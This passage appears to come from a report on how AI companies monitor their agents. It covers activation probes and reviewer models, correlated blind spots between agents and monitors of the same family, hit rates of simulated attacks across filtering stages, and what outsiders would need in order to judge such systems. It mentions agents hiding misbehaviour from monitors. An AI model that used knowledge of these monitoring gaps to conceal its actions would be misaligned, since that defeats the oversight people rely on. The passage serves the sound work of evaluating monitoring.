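Some relatedness between agents and monitors is unavoidable in a layered system. A probe is trained on one model's activations, so it has the same blind spots for every copy of that model, and a new model may need a new probe. The company has more choice over the reviewing model. A reviewer from the agents' own family may overlook the same mistakes they do, in which case using one from another family on a sample of runs could be worth the extra cost.

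### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has also tested its offline monitoring with simulated attacks. Earlier in 2026, it reported how often its monitors flagged them, but not how many of the flagged transcripts passed later filters and reached a human reviewer. In the worked example, those filters lower the hit rate from 90% at the probe to 73% at human review. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been the only companies that had published anything about their offline monitoring, so there was no account from Google DeepMind for comparison.

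The two companies had not published enough by then for outsiders to judge how well either system worked as a whole. Outsiders would need to know what share of agents' work the monitors read in each kind of deployment, how many simulated attacks reach a reviewer who then escalates them, and how much time passes between attack and detection. They would also need evidence that the simulated attacks resemble what a misaligned model would really do. To estimate the reviewers' workload, they would need the daily number of flags and the average time a reviewer spends on each. The most useful figures on relatedness would be miss rates for each combination of agent and monitor model, with repeated instances of the same fault reported together.

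A count of flags would be hard to interpret without those figures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training and internal deployment among the ways OpenAI measures how well its models behave. Suppose true flags fall from 80 a month to 40. Harmful runs may have halved from 100 to 50, with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or there may still be 100, with the monitor catching only 40%. Agents might also have become better at hiding misbehaviour, and OpenAI discusses how to monitor them without giving them an incentive to hide it.

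OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These evaluations may provide independent measurements of monitoring. With access to internal transcripts, assessors could have monitors from several model families read the same runs. They could also plant the same fault in one run and then in 100 runs, and compare how often and how quickly a person reports it.
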